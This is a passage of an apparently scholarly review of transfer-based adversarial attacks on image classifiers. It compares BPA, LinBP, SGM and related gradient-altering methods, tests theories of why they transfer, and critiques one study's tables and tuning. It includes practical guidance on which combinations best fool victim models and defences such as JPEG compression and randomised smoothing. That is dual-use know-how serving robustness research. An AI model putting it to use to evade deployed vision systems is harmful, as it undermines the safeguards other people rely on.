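The figures show that BPA's gradient still points uphill on the surrogate, on average, despite its wrong derivatives, but they can't show that it does so more accurately than the true gradient. PGD and MI-FGSM don't depend on the gradient's overall length, so a fairer measure would replace g with its sign. The true gradient would still increase the surrogate's loss most for small steps, so it would be more informative to measure the effect of full-sized steps and the victims' losses.

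### A smoother version of the loss

Another explanation is that the altered gradient approximates the slope of a smoother loss. The true gradient gives no weight to units that are about to switch on, and in the earlier four-unit example this gave the attack the wrong direction for all but the shortest steps. A rule that gives these units some weight could give a better direction for longer steps.

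If so, it should also help against the surrogate itself when the steps are large, and it does. A single LinBP step beat the true gradient on the VGG-19 surrogate, as described earlier. Guo and colleagues found a smaller advantage on ImageNet, where a single step of 0.05 fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 90.52% of images with LinBP and 86.46% with the true gradient. They suggest that LinBP's occasional advantage on the surrogate makes sense if LinBP is viewed as a form of BPDA. Not every change to the backward pass has this effect. SGM, which only shrinks the gradient from residual branches, lowered the single-step rate to 84.30%.

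There is also good evidence that smoothing can improve transfer without altered derivatives. The variance-reduced attack adds random noise to the image many times and averages the true gradients. This average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over noisy copies of the image. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared this attack with PGD at a budget of 16/255. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, the attack raised the average success rate on seven victim models from 41.9% to 69.9%. Smoothing the loss alone can therefore produce a gain as large as those of LinBP and BPA, although this doesn't prove that those methods work by smoothing.

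LinBP and BPA need not follow the gradient of any function. On its own, each of BPA's rules is the derivative of a smooth function, but BPA evaluates the rules at activations that come from ReLU and max-pooling, so the chain rule does not apply to the combination.

A loss with two inputs shows what can go wrong:

J = ½ · (ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂))²

Where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, J equals ½x₁² and its true gradient is (x₁, 0). LinBP sets both ReLU derivatives to 1 and gets (x₁, x₁), which is not the gradient of any function. If it were, integrating it around a closed path would give zero, because the integral is the total change in the function and the path ends where it began. On the square path from (1, −2) to (2, −2), then to (2, −1), to (1, −1) and back to the start, the four sides contribute 1.5, 2, −1.5 and −1 for LinBP, which add up to 1. For the true gradient they contribute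 1.5, 0, −1.5 and 0, which add up to 0.

*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) applies the same test to networks whose units emit all-or-nothing pulses. Researchers train such networks with surrogate gradients, which use a smooth substitute for the derivative of the pulse and are unrelated to surrogate models. The actual derivatives summed to zero around a closed circle in the space of the network's parameters, but the surrogate gradients did not, and the difference was too large to be numerical error.

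An attack with altered derivatives is therefore not guaranteed to climb towards a maximum, even of an implicit smoothed loss, and could in principle cycle. This may not matter much with ten steps and a small perturbation budget. But the smoothing explanation can only be approximate for LinBP and BPA, whereas it is exact for an attack that averages true gradients over noise.

### A convergence theory for LinBP

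In *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue mathematically that LinBP reaches a good adversarial example in fewer steps. They analyse a network with one hidden layer, V · ReLU(Wx), whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. They assume that an optimal adversarial example x\* exists, and that the attack tries to reduce the squared difference between the network's output at the current input and its output at x\*.

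The effect of LinBP is easy to follow in this setting. If w is a vector of standard normal weights, the average of w · ReLU(w · x) is x/2. LinBP leaves out the mask that records which units are active at x, so its expected gradient is the difference between two such averages, one for x and one for x\*. Up to a constant c, that is

c · (x − x\*)

Subtracting this gradient moves x straight towards x\*. The true gradient has an extra term:

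c · (x − x\*) + (c/π) · (Θ · x\* − (‖x\*‖/‖x‖) · sin Θ · x)

where Θ is the angle between x and x\*. The extra term arises because the mask removes units that are inactive at x, including those that would be active at x\*. This is a precise version of the idea that the true gradient misses units about to switch on.

From these formulas, Li and colleagues prove that if the step size is small enough, the expected distance to x\* after any given number of steps is no greater with LinBP than with the true gradient. This condition is easier to meet when there are few steps. In their simulations, LinBP's gradient was about 1.65 times as long as the true one, but LinBP kept its advantage when they normalised both. Model training was also faster with LinBP at first, but normalising the gradients removed much of that advantage.

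The theory has limited relevance to real attacks because its starting point and target are far apart. In the simulation, the values of x\* typically differ from those of the starting point by about 2.4, while the perturbation budget is 0.25, so the attack could never reach the "optimal" example. When x\* is close to x, the extra term shrinks to at most about Θ/π of the main one, where Θ is the angle between x and x\*. For an image with typical colour values around 0.5 and a target within 8/255 of it, Θ is at most about 0.06 radians, and the two expected gradients differ by only about 2%. Trained networks are not random, and the difference in them may be much larger, but this theorem would not explain it.

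Li and colleagues did find a large effect in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with five steps of 2/255 and full access to the attacked model, LinBP raised the success rate from 71.37% to 97.80% on VGG-16 and from 58.25% to 82.56% on DenseNet-161. With 500 steps, both gradients reached 100%, which fits a theory about how fast the attack converges. However, they describe dividing each gradient by its largest component. If they did this instead of taking the sign, most pixels moved by much less than 2/255 per step, and a gradient with more evenly sized components would have changed the image more in total. This may explain some of LinBP's advantage.

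The theorem and these experiments concern an attack on a known model, so they don't explain why LinBP still does better on victim models after hundreds of steps, when speed should no longer matter.

### Less overfitting to the surrogate

The exact set of units that an image activates depends on the surrogate's weights. An attack that follows the true gradient for many steps can exploit details of this activation pattern that no other network shares. A cruder gradient might lose these details and keep what networks have in common. This would explain why most of LinBP's gain on ImageNet appears after the first step.

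Random masking also makes the gradient cruder, but it never raised the average success rate. If imprecision helps transfer, it must therefore be of a more specific kind.

Fitting the surrogate less well isn't enough to explain better transfer either. Untargeted attacks usually succeed on the surrogate almost every time, so differences in fit are easier to see in Guo and colleagues' targeted attacks. At a budget of 16/255 with Inception v3 as surrogate, LinBP cut the success rate on the surrogate from 99.98% to 4.26% and barely raised it on the victims. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, LinBP helped much more on the victims but still succeeded on the surrogate 99.16% of the time. A later benchmark also found that BPA succeeded less often on its own surrogate, but given the LinBP results, this may not be why BPA transfers better.

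Extra steps with the true gradient also do not always harm transfer. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments at a budget of 0.05, going from one step to 100 raised the average success rate on five victim models from 55.1% to 71.2%. On ImageNet at 0.03, going from one step to 300 lowered it from 26.2% to 22.2%. LinBP improved the multi-step attack in both cases. Overfitting may well partly explain its gain on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 LinBP helped even though extra steps with the true gradient also improved transfer.

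### Interactions between parts of the perturbation

Zhang and colleagues make the overfitting idea measurable. They divide a perturbation into regions and measure how much more the regions raise the loss together than separately. If changing region A or region B alone raises the loss by 1, and changing both raises it by 3, the interaction between them is 1. The full definition averages this quantity over different choices of which other regions are also perturbed. They claim that perturbations with smaller interactions transfer better, and that twelve known methods, including LinBP, all work by reducing interactions.

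Approximating the loss by a quadratic function links interactions to many-step attacks. The sum of all interactions in a perturbation δ is δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so it measures how strongly the loss curves along δ. Taking many tiny steps with total size β multiplies the gradient's component in a direction of curvature λ by (exp(βλ) − 1)/λ, whereas a single step of the same total size multiplies every component by β. With β = 1, both attacks multiply the component in a flat direction by 1, but in a direction of curvature 2 the many-step attack multiplies it by 3.2. The many-step attack therefore gradually turns towards the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most.

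Zhang and colleagues think this hurts transfer because the second most likely class often differs between networks. An attack with large interactions concentrates on the surrogate's second most likely class, which may have a low probability under the victim. On 50 ImageNet images, they attacked DenseNets with perturbations from ResNets and vice versa, and found a strong negative correlation between interactions and transfer. Adding a penalty on interactions to PGD gave more convincing evidence. With ResNet-34 as surrogate, the penalty raised the average success rate on seven victims from 41.9% to 69.6%, almost exactly the rate of the variance-reduced attack. These rates count the best perturbation each attack found over 100 steps.

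The case for LinBP in particular is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues prove that LinBP's perturbations have interactions no larger than those of an ordinary multi-step attack, if both perturbations have the same l2 length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). The proof assumes a quadratic loss, infinitely many tiny steps, only two classes, and a perturbation that does not significantly change which ReLUs are active. It also ignores the sign and clipping operations.

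Under these assumptions, almost any change to the gradient would satisfy the proposition. If the active units are fixed and there are two classes, the network's output is a single linear score, w · x + b. The true gradient always points along w, and the loss curves only along w. An ordinary attack therefore puts its whole perturbation along w and has the largest interactions possible for its length. Any other perturbation of that length has equal or smaller interactions, even random noise, which hardly transfers. The proposition also covers LinBP with 15 changed ReLUs on VGG-19, which transferred much worse than the true gradient. So the proposition can't explain why some backward rules help and others don't. Fixing the active units also excludes the possibility that LinBP works by accounting in advance for units that switch on.

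### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The truncation and anticipation explanations differ on which inactive units should matter. To test them, an experimenter could restore the gradient only to units just below zero, or only to the same number of units far below zero, rescaling each branch to its original norm in both cases. If zeros are harmful in themselves, the two versions should help about equally. If the benefit comes from units about to switch on, the first version should provide nearly all of it.

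To distinguish anticipation from overfitting, one could take a single sign step from the same image with each gradient and record the loss on the surrogate and on the victims at many step lengths. If the altered gradient helps because it is smoother and better anticipates the loss farther from the image, it should raise the surrogate's loss more than the true gradient does beyond some step length. If it helps only by leaving out the surrogate's peculiarities, it should raise the victims' losses more than the true gradient does, but the true gradient should remain at least as effective on the surrogate at every step length. Repeating the measurement at later steps of an attack would show whether the advantage grows as the attack proceeds.

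Another way to test for overfitting is to train several surrogates with the same architecture from different random starting weights. Averaging their true gradients should cancel much of what is specific to each model. Comparing this average with the average of their BPA gradients would show how much of BPA's advantage remains. A large remaining advantage would be evidence against the explanation that BPA helps by reducing overfitting to one set of weights, but it could still help by reducing overfitting to the shared architecture.

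VGG-19 is a good test case for the interaction account because LinBP transferred better than the true gradient there with three changed ReLUs and far worse with 15. Measuring the interactions in all three kinds of perturbation at equal length would show whether they correctly rank the attacks by how well they transfer. For the account to hold, the version with 15 changed ReLUs would need to have the largest interactions, the reverse of what the two-class proof implies.

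## Gains across attack methods in the 2023 study

Wang and colleagues measured BPA's effect on success rates under many conditions, though why it works is unsettled. They made perturbations on two surrogates, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and tested them on nine victims: six ordinary networks and three trained with ensemble adversarial training. Unless otherwise noted, the perturbation budget is 8/255, the attack takes ten steps, the test set is 5,000 ImageNet images that every victim classifies correctly before the attack, and each rate is an average over the nine victims. Their published code comes with a different list of images for each surrogate, so small differences between the results for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 mean little.

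### The base attacks and the rival methods

BPA only supplies a gradient, so an attacker can add it to any base attack that uses one. The study covers PGD, MI-FGSM and three more elaborate base attacks.

VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient with the help of gradients at random points nearby. In the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, the correction is

V(x) = (average of ∇J(x′, y) over points x′ near x) − ∇J(x, y)

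and the attack adds V to the current gradient before the momentum step. If both gradients come from the same image, the two ∇J(x, y) terms cancel and only the average over the neighbourhood remains. The BPA paper describes a version that takes V from the previous step, so there the cancellation is only approximate. In both versions the attack roughly follows the slope of a smoothed loss. The BPA experiments sample 20 points per step.

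SSA converts the image into frequency components, rescales them at random, converts the result back and averages the gradient over 20 such copies. The third base attack, the intermediate level attack (ILA), refines a finished adversarial example using the activations of a middle layer.

The tests compare BPA with SGM, LinBP and Ghost, each of which an attacker can also add to a base attack. Ghost applies dropout throughout the surrogate, randomly removing some activations, so the attack runs on a set of slightly different networks instead of one.

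### Results on ResNet-50

The table lists the base attacks from weakest to strongest. The last column gives BPA's lead over the best of its three rivals.

| Base attack | Unchanged | Ghost | SGM | LinBP | BPA | Gain from BPA | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.6% | 19.5% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 37.1% | 19.5 | 7.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.9% | 29.8% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 47.0% | 20.2 | 11.2 |
| ILA | 30.5% | 31.5% | 36.2% | 38.1% | 47.3% | 16.8 | 9.2 |
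| SSA | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.8% | 44.2% | 46.5% | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.2% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 45.2% | 53.5% | 12.3 | 5.1 |

BPA comes first with every base attack on each of the nine victims. It adds about 20 points to the two simplest attacks and about 12 or 13 to the two strongest. Its lead is narrowest with SSA, at 2.25 points over LinBP. On SENet, that lead is only 0.42 points, well within the sampling error of about ±1.4 points on a single rate.

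The smaller gains are unlikely to be due to a lack of room for improvement, although an attack that already succeeds often does have fewer images left to fool. At a budget of 16/255, unmodified PGD succeeds on 35.0% of images, about as often as SSA does at 8/255, and BPA raises that to 66.1%. The comparison is not exact, because a better direction helps more when the attack can move further along it, but a starting rate of about 35% clearly leaves room for a gain much larger than 13 points.

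A better explanation is that BPA's effect overlaps with those of VMI-FGSM and SSA. Both attacks average gradients over many altered copies of the image, which smooths the loss. If BPA helps partly by approximating a smoother loss, these attacks already provide part of that benefit.

The overlap is clearest with SSA. According to the code's instructions, SSA runs on top of MI-FGSM, and it raises that attack's success rate from 26.9% to 33.3%. Once MI-FGSM uses BPA, however, adding SSA doesn't raise the average, which goes from 47.0% to 46.5%. With LinBP, SSA still adds 8.4 points, which brings LinBP close to BPA. Most of BPA's lead over LinBP with MI-FGSM came from the pooling rule, so the pooling rule and SSA may have similar effects on ResNet-50. The VGG-19 results are evidence against this, because SSA and BPA combine well there even though the network has five pooling layers.

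BPA also takes little compute. VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, one at the current image and 20 around it, while MI-FGSM with BPA computes only one. MI-FGSM with BPA still beats unmodified VMI-FGSM on all nine victim models, by 5.8 points on average. For an attacker with limited computing power, this result is a stronger argument for BPA than its lead over LinBP.

### Input transformations

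SSA belongs to a family of attacks that transform the image before computing the gradient. An appendix tests four others. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image, TIM blurs the gradient to approximate an average over shifted copies, SIN averages over copies with scaled-down pixel values, and DA averages over noisy copies.

Most of these results are unusable. In the version that Wang and colleagues published at NeurIPS, the results for DIM and DA are identical to the second decimal in all 45 combinations of method and victim. The BPA row for TIM repeats the same nine figures, although the other TIM rows differ. Two different attacks on 5,000 images would almost never produce even one matching row, so someone must have copied results into the wrong place. At most one of the three BPA rows can be right, and the table doesn't show which.

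The 2023 study claims that BPA improves transferability with TIM, DIM and DA, but it gives only one set of BPA figures for the three attacks, averaging 55.8%. If the whole table block containing those figures is for either DIM or DA, BPA improved that attack by 13.0 points and beat SGM, the best rival, by 6.1 points. If the BPA figures are for TIM, the study has no BPA results for DIM or DA.

BPA raises SIN's success rate from 39.1% to 50.0%, while SGM raises it to 48.0%. BPA's 2.0-point lead is the smallest in the ResNet-50 tests, and it comes entirely from the ensemble-trained victim models, where BPA is ahead by 7.8 points. On the six ordinary victim models, SGM is ahead by about one point.

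### VGG-19

BPA's advantage looks much larger on VGG-19. SGM is missing from these tests because the network has no skip connections.

| Base attack | Unchanged | Ghost | LinBP | BPA | Gain from BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 14.1% | 14.2% | 15.0% | 29.3% | 15.2 |
| ILA | 18.9% | 19.1% | 19.7% | 31.5% | 12.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 20.8% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 37.4% | 16.6 |
| SSA | 30.3% | 30.3% | 32.4% | 46.0% | 15.7 |
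| VMI-FGSM | 35.2% | 35.3% | 34.2% | 49.4% | 14.2 |

On VGG-19, the gain from BPA is about the same for weak and strong base attacks. It is 15.2 points with PGD, the weakest, and 14.2 with VMI-FGSM, the strongest, so the overlap seen on ResNet-50 does not hold for every model. VGG-19 has more pooling layers than ResNet-50 and fewer paths that bypass its ReLUs, so changing the derivatives may correct more there than averaging over copies can, but no experiment tests this.

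LinBP and Ghost improve the attacks very little. Wang and colleagues write that the model-related methods consistently beat the unmodified attacks on VGG-19, but LinBP does slightly worse than unmodified MI-FGSM and one point worse than unmodified VMI-FGSM.

LinBP's weakness on VGG-19 is surprising, because its best setting in the ConBP experiments added 9 points on an ImageNet-trained VGG-19. That setting changed only three ReLUs, and changing nine or more ruined the attack. The BPA paper doesn't say where the changes start in VGG-19. The code's instructions describe one option that sets the first changed layer for both LinBP and BPA. If Wang and colleagues chose a layer that suited BPA and used it for both, LinBP could have changed far more ReLUs than works best for it.

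### CIFAR-10 and the strength of the LinBP baseline

The CIFAR-10 experiment gives more reason for doubt. It uses PGD on VGG-19 at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, which is almost the same set-up as the original 2020 LinBP experiments. The table shows averages over a wide ResNet, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, which both studies include among their victims.

| Study and attack | True gradient | LinBP | BPA |
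|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP study, one step | 40.6% | 57.1% | – |
| LinBP study, many steps | 63.7% | 91.2% | – |
| BPA study, PGD | 65.1% | 66.8% | 72.6% |

The true gradient does about equally well in the two multi-step rows, so the networks and images seem comparable. But LinBP adds 27.5 points in its own study and only 1.7 in the BPA study. The number of steps can't easily explain this difference, because LinBP already added 16.5 points with a single step. BPA's 72.6% is also low compared with LinBP's 2020 results.

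The BPA study probably ran LinBP with an unsuitable setting in its CIFAR-10 test, though a difference in the trained weights could also play a part. Authors look for the best setting of their own method, so LinBP should do somewhat better in the LinBP study, but a 24-point advantage is far more than this would explain. The CIFAR-10 test is therefore very weak evidence on whether BPA beats LinBP, and it makes BPA's large lead over LinBP on the ImageNet VGG-19 hard to trust.

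BPA's improvement over the unmodified attack doesn't depend on how competing methods were configured. On CIFAR-10, BPA raises the success rate across all five victim models by a modest 6.7 points, from 52.4% to 59.1%. On ImageNet, with the same surrogate architecture, it doubles PGD's success rate.

### A larger budget

With PGD on ResNet-50, doubling the budget to 16/255 raises every method's success rate.

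| Method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.6% | 35.0% |
| Ghost | 19.5% | 37.4% |
| SGM | 26.3% | 46.9% |
| LinBP | 29.3% | 55.0% |
| BPA | 37.1% | 66.1% |

In this test, PGD with BPA at 8/255 did slightly better than unmodified PGD at 16/255, so changing the derivatives helped slightly more than doubling the maximum change to each colour value.

BPA's lead over LinBP grows from 7.8 to 11.1 percentage points at the larger budget. On DenseNet and MobileNet v2, the two methods are within 7 points of each other because both succeed on more than 86% of images. The lead is larger on models that are harder to attack, such as PNASNet, where BPA succeeds on 70.26% of images and LinBP on 53.84%.

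### Defended victims

Wang and colleagues also tested six defences. HGD and NRP are networks trained to clean the image before classification. R&P randomly resizes and pads the image, and JPEG compression is meant to remove the perturbation. NIPS-r3 comes from a 2017 defence competition. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote, which allows a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. The table gives the results for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50.

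| Defence | Unchanged | Best rival | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 16.64% | 24.80% | 34.30% |
| R&P | 8.04% | 11.02% | 17.84% |
| NIPS-r3 | 9.92% | 13.26% | 22.04% |
| JPEG | 16.68% | 20.56% | 30.86% |
| RS | 13.00% | 14.00% | 17.50% |
| NRP | 13.32% | 14.38% | 15.96% |

BPA roughly doubles the success rate against the first four defences, but it adds only 2.6 points against NRP and 4.5 against RS. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the gain against NRP is 0.26 points. NRP may remove the perturbation regardless of which gradient produced it.

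The RS figures are also less precise than the others. Of the 18 rates in the two defence tables, 17 are exact multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test on 200 images. (The exception, 8.45%, may be a misprint.) At a rate near 15%, 200 images give a 95% margin of error of about ±5 points, so the 4.5-point gain could be due to chance. Using the same images for every method would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

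The tables do not show how often each defended system misclassifies clean images. A system that blurs, compresses or adds noise to its input will get some of them wrong, and those errors count as successes for the attack. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the success rates.

### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues ran 300 steps of size 1/255 with the logit loss, which uses the surrogate's raw score for the target class instead of its probability.

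| Surrogate and base attack | Unchanged | LinBP | BPA | BPA on its best victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 1.3% | 5.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 0.6% | 4.3% | 8.5% | 23.3% |
| VGG-19, PGD | 2.1% | 1.8% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| VGG-19, MI-FGSM | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 7.1% |

These are BPA's largest relative gains, with a sevenfold increase for PGD on ResNet-50, but the attack still fails most of the time. Every victim model assigns the chosen class to fewer than 24% of the images, and every ensemble-trained victim to fewer than 3%. Success rates vary widely around the average and are much higher against a DenseNet than against an ensemble-trained Inception network.

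In the study, momentum helped every untargeted attack but hurt targeted attacks. BPA's success rate on VGG-19 fell the most, from 10.0% to 2.9%.

Wang and colleagues note that LinBP lowers the targeted success rate on VGG-19. They suggest that a constant derivative gives an imprecise gradient there, because VGG-19 has no skip connections and LinBP can change only ReLU. That may be right, but an unsuitable starting layer would also lower the rate.

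### Combining BPA with its rivals

SGM and Ghost change parts of the computation that BPA doesn't, so an attacker can combine either with all of BPA. SGM multiplies the gradient from each residual branch by 0.5, whatever rules produced it. Ghost randomly alters the activations, and BPA then applies its rules to them.

LinBP is different because it and BPA both replace the derivative of ReLU. As explained earlier, "LinBP+BPA" most likely combines LinBP's linear rule with BPA's pooling rule. If so, the row measures what the pooling rule adds to LinBP, without the SiLU rule.

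| Method | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | VGG-19, PGD | VGG-19, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA alone | 37.1% | 47.0% | 29.3% | 37.4% |
| Ghost+BPA | 36.4% | 48.5% | 28.6% | 37.4% |
| SGM+BPA | 44.5% | 53.5% | – | – |
| LinBP+BPA | 42.5% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 32.2% |

All four methods in the table beat Ghost, SGM and LinBP without BPA, and Wang and colleagues stress this comparison. For an attacker who already has BPA, a comparison with the first row is more useful. Ghost adds almost nothing to BPA. SGM adds 7.4 points with PGD and 6.5 with MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM with both SGM and BPA matches VMI-FGSM with BPA alone (53.5%) using a small fraction of the computation. SGM and BPA combined with SIN reach 58.8%, the highest average the study reports at 8/255.

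The gain from SGM suggests that BPA leaves the gradient from the residual branches too large. SGM halves that gradient and LinBP re-normalises it, but both corrections work only in networks with skip connections. This fits the results for LinBP+BPA, which beats BPA on ResNet-50 but does worse on VGG-19. Re-normalising the branches in BPA would be a simple test of this idea.

### Errors in the paper and choices that favour BPA

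The largest numerical error in the main text concerns these combinations. Wang and colleagues state that BPA improves LinBP by 13.23 points with PGD and 20.94 with MI-FGSM. The first figure matches their table, but the second should be about 14.2, since the averages are 35.8% and 50.0%. No combination in the table has an average improvement above 18.7 points. The preprint and the published version both contain this error and the duplicated rows for input transformations.

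The tables and poster also contain smaller errors. The ablation table gives PGD's success rate on SENet as 17.40%, but the main table gives it as 17.14%. The conference poster by Wang and colleagues captions the VGG-19 results as ResNet-50, so someone who reads only the poster would be misled about both BPA's success rates and its lead.

In the VGG-19 table, the 27.06% score for PGD with BPA on Inception-ResNet v2 may be a misprint. It is higher than the 26.24% on Inception v3, whereas in the other 19 rows the Inception-ResNet v2 score is 2 to 10 points lower. Ghost+BPA, whose other scores are very close to those of PGD with BPA, scores 20.22% on Inception-ResNet v2. If the true figure for PGD with BPA were about 20%, its average would drop from 29.3% to 28.5%, which would not change any conclusion.

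The instructions for reproducing the main results don't match the paper exactly either. They set the budget to 0.03 and the step size to 0.006, both about 4% below the stated 8/255 and 1.6/255. This affects all methods equally. The SGM command also sets the option "sgm_lambda" to 1.0, whereas the paper gives SGM's decay factor as 0.5. If that option is the decay factor, setting it to 1.0 switches SGM off. The published SGM results are well above those of unmodified PGD, so they can't have come from such a run, but someone who copied the command might underestimate SGM.

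None of these errors affects the main ResNet-50 table, where the rates match the stated leads over the best rival. The choice of settings is a more general concern. Wang and colleagues chose BPA's starting layer, and its temperature coefficient for ResNet-50, by testing on the same nine victim models that appear in the results, with MI-FGSM as the base attack. They ran SGM and LinBP with one fixed setting each. BPA's largest lead on ResNet-50 is also with MI-FGSM, as one would expect if tuning helped, although the difference could easily have another cause.

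Tuning can't account for a gain of 20 points over the unmodified attack. It matters more for narrow leads, such as the 2.25 points with SSA, which a different decay factor for SGM or a different starting layer for LinBP might reverse. Choosing every method's settings on one group of victim models and reporting the results on another would be a cleaner design.

The problem extends beyond BPA. According to the 2026 survey, which has the same first author, some earlier studies of transfer attacks "may not have conducted equitable comparisons".

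## How the methods rank in broader benchmarks

The BPA study tuned BPA on the same victims that appear in its results, and its six ordinary victims are all convolutional networks. A larger benchmark from the same year has a better tuning procedure and a more varied set of victims. It compares more than 30 transfer attacks on 25 ImageNet models, including SGM, LinBP and ConBP but not BPA.

Ten of the models serve as surrogates. Five are convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3, EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B). Four are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to relate the patches to one another. The tenth, Mixer-B, also works on patches but uses fully connected layers instead of attention.

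The experimenters tuned each attack for each surrogate on 500 images that they kept out of the final test, with the other surrogates as victims. They then repeated the test on 15 more victims that they had not used for tuning (seven convolutional networks and eight transformers). The score is the victims' average accuracy on the perturbed images, so a lower score means a stronger attack. An accuracy of 90% means an untargeted success rate of 10%.

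### A simple and a strong base attack

The benchmark runs these methods on top of two base attacks. One is plain I-FGSM. The other, called the augmented attack here, uses a form of momentum and randomly changes the image before each gradient computation by adding noise, dropping patches, and resizing, padding and shifting it. The experimenters chose this combination because it gave the lowest average victim accuracy of all those they tried.

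The table gives average accuracy on the 15 additional victims for the convolutional surrogates at a budget of 8/255. SGM needs skip connections, so it has no score on VGG-19 or Inception v3. ConBP has no score on the last two surrogates because they contain only smooth activation functions.

| Surrogate | Base attack | True gradient | SGM | LinBP | ConBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 90.0% | 76.9% | 78.8% | 76.6% |
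| ResNet-50 | Augmented | 52.4% | 49.9% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| VGG-19 | I-FGSM | 91.1% | – | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| VGG-19 | Augmented | 57.1% | – | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Inception v3 | I-FGSM | 95.2% | – | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Inception v3 | Augmented | 69.7% | – | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | I-FGSM | 96.4% | 85.6% | 98.0% | – |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Augmented | 55.5% | 39.6% | 93.9% | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | I-FGSM | 89.5% | 80.2% | 92.0% | – |
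| ConvNeXt-B | Augmented | 42.5% | 33.5% | 30.8% | – |

Adding SGM, ConBP or LinBP to I-FGSM on ResNet-50 lowers victim accuracy by 11 to 13 points. These gains mostly disappear with the augmented attack, where SGM lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, ConBP lowers it by 0.7, and LinBP makes the attack slightly weaker. The victims still classify about half of the images correctly under the augmented attack, so it has room to improve.

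The most likely reason is that augmentation and the backward rules have overlapping effects. The augmented attack computes each gradient on a randomly altered image, and its momentum averages these gradients over the steps. This smooths the loss much as VMI-FGSM and SSA do, and those are the two base attacks that BPA improved least on ResNet-50. Augmentation also has a far larger effect than any of the three backward rules, lowering victim accuracy on ResNet-50 by almost 38 points by itself.

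The surrogate matters as much as the base attack. On VGG-19, LinBP and ConBP add 5 or 6 points to I-FGSM and about 1 to the augmented attack. On Inception v3, they help I-FGSM a little but seriously weaken the augmented attack, although ConBP weakens it only half as much as LinBP does. On EfficientNetV2-M, LinBP cancels nearly all the gain from augmentation.

ConvNeXt-B shows the reverse pattern. LinBP weakens I-FGSM there, but it strengthens the augmented attack by 11.7 points and brings victim accuracy down to 30.8%, the lowest figure for any attack on these 15 victims. So a test with I-FGSM alone would have steered an attacker away from the best combination in the benchmark. (LinBP weakened both base attacks on the other five surrogates.)

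LinBP's largest losses would be unlikely with careful tuning. An attacker can always change only the last activation layer, which changed LinBP's success rate by less than a point in the ConBP experiments on VGG-19. A loss of 38 points suggests that the search for settings left out such mild versions, or that the settings were carried over from I-FGSM and did not suit the augmented attack. LinBP's average over all ten surrogates, which rises from 52.7% to 64.1% with the augmented attack, therefore probably understates how well it can perform.

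SGM's gains are much more consistent. It strengthens both base attacks on all eight surrogates that have skip connections, by 2.3 to 16.8 points with the augmented attack. SGM only shrinks the gradient from the residual branches, and a similar correction accounted for most of LinBP's gain on ResNet-50 in the ConBP experiments. This correction may be the more reliable part of the backward-pass methods, though one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

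The pattern on ResNet-50 is the same at a larger budget of 16/255. On the nine tuning victims, the three methods lower accuracy from 77.0% to between 46.7% and 51.0% with I-FGSM. With the augmented attack, they change accuracy from 15.3% to between 12.6% and 15.4%.

These averages also hide large differences between victims. SGM with the augmented attack, run on ResNet-50 at 8/255, reduced accuracy to 2.7% on VGG-19 and 7.9% on Inception v3, but only to 48.3% on the transformer ViT-B. An attack can therefore look almost perfect in a study that tests it only on older convolutional models.

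### Equal numbers of gradient computations

Attacks that average gradients over many copies of an image compute more gradients per step, so a comparison at equal numbers of steps favours them. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (Huang and Kong, 2022) compared its averaging attack with LinBP at equal numbers of gradient computations.

Their attack, TAIG, borrows a technique for measuring how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. It follows a path from a black image to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Pixel values are never negative, so on a straight path the sign of the result for pixel i depends only on the average

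(1/S) · Σₛ ∂f(s · x / S)/∂xᵢ

where f is the surrogate's score for the true class and s runs over S brightness levels. This version, TAIG-S, simply averages the gradients of darkened copies. The stronger version, TAIG-R, also adds random noise to the points on the path. Both compute 30 gradients per step.

The table shows average success rates against five convolutional victim models, using 5,000 images and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In the last column, TAIG-R uses LinBP's gradients instead of the true ones.

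| Budget | Gradients per image | LinBP | TAIG-S | TAIG-R | LinBP with TAIG-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 600 | 15.6% | 13.6% | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| 8/255 | 1,500 | 45.4% | 33.3% | 53.7% | 70.4% |
| 16/255 | 3,000 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 88.2% | 97.0% |

With 1,500 gradients per image, TAIG-R beats LinBP at every budget. But LinBP had already reached 46.0% at 8/255 with its usual 300 steps, and the other 1,200 gradients did not improve that result. The comparison is therefore of little use to an attacker who can compute only a few hundred gradients per image.

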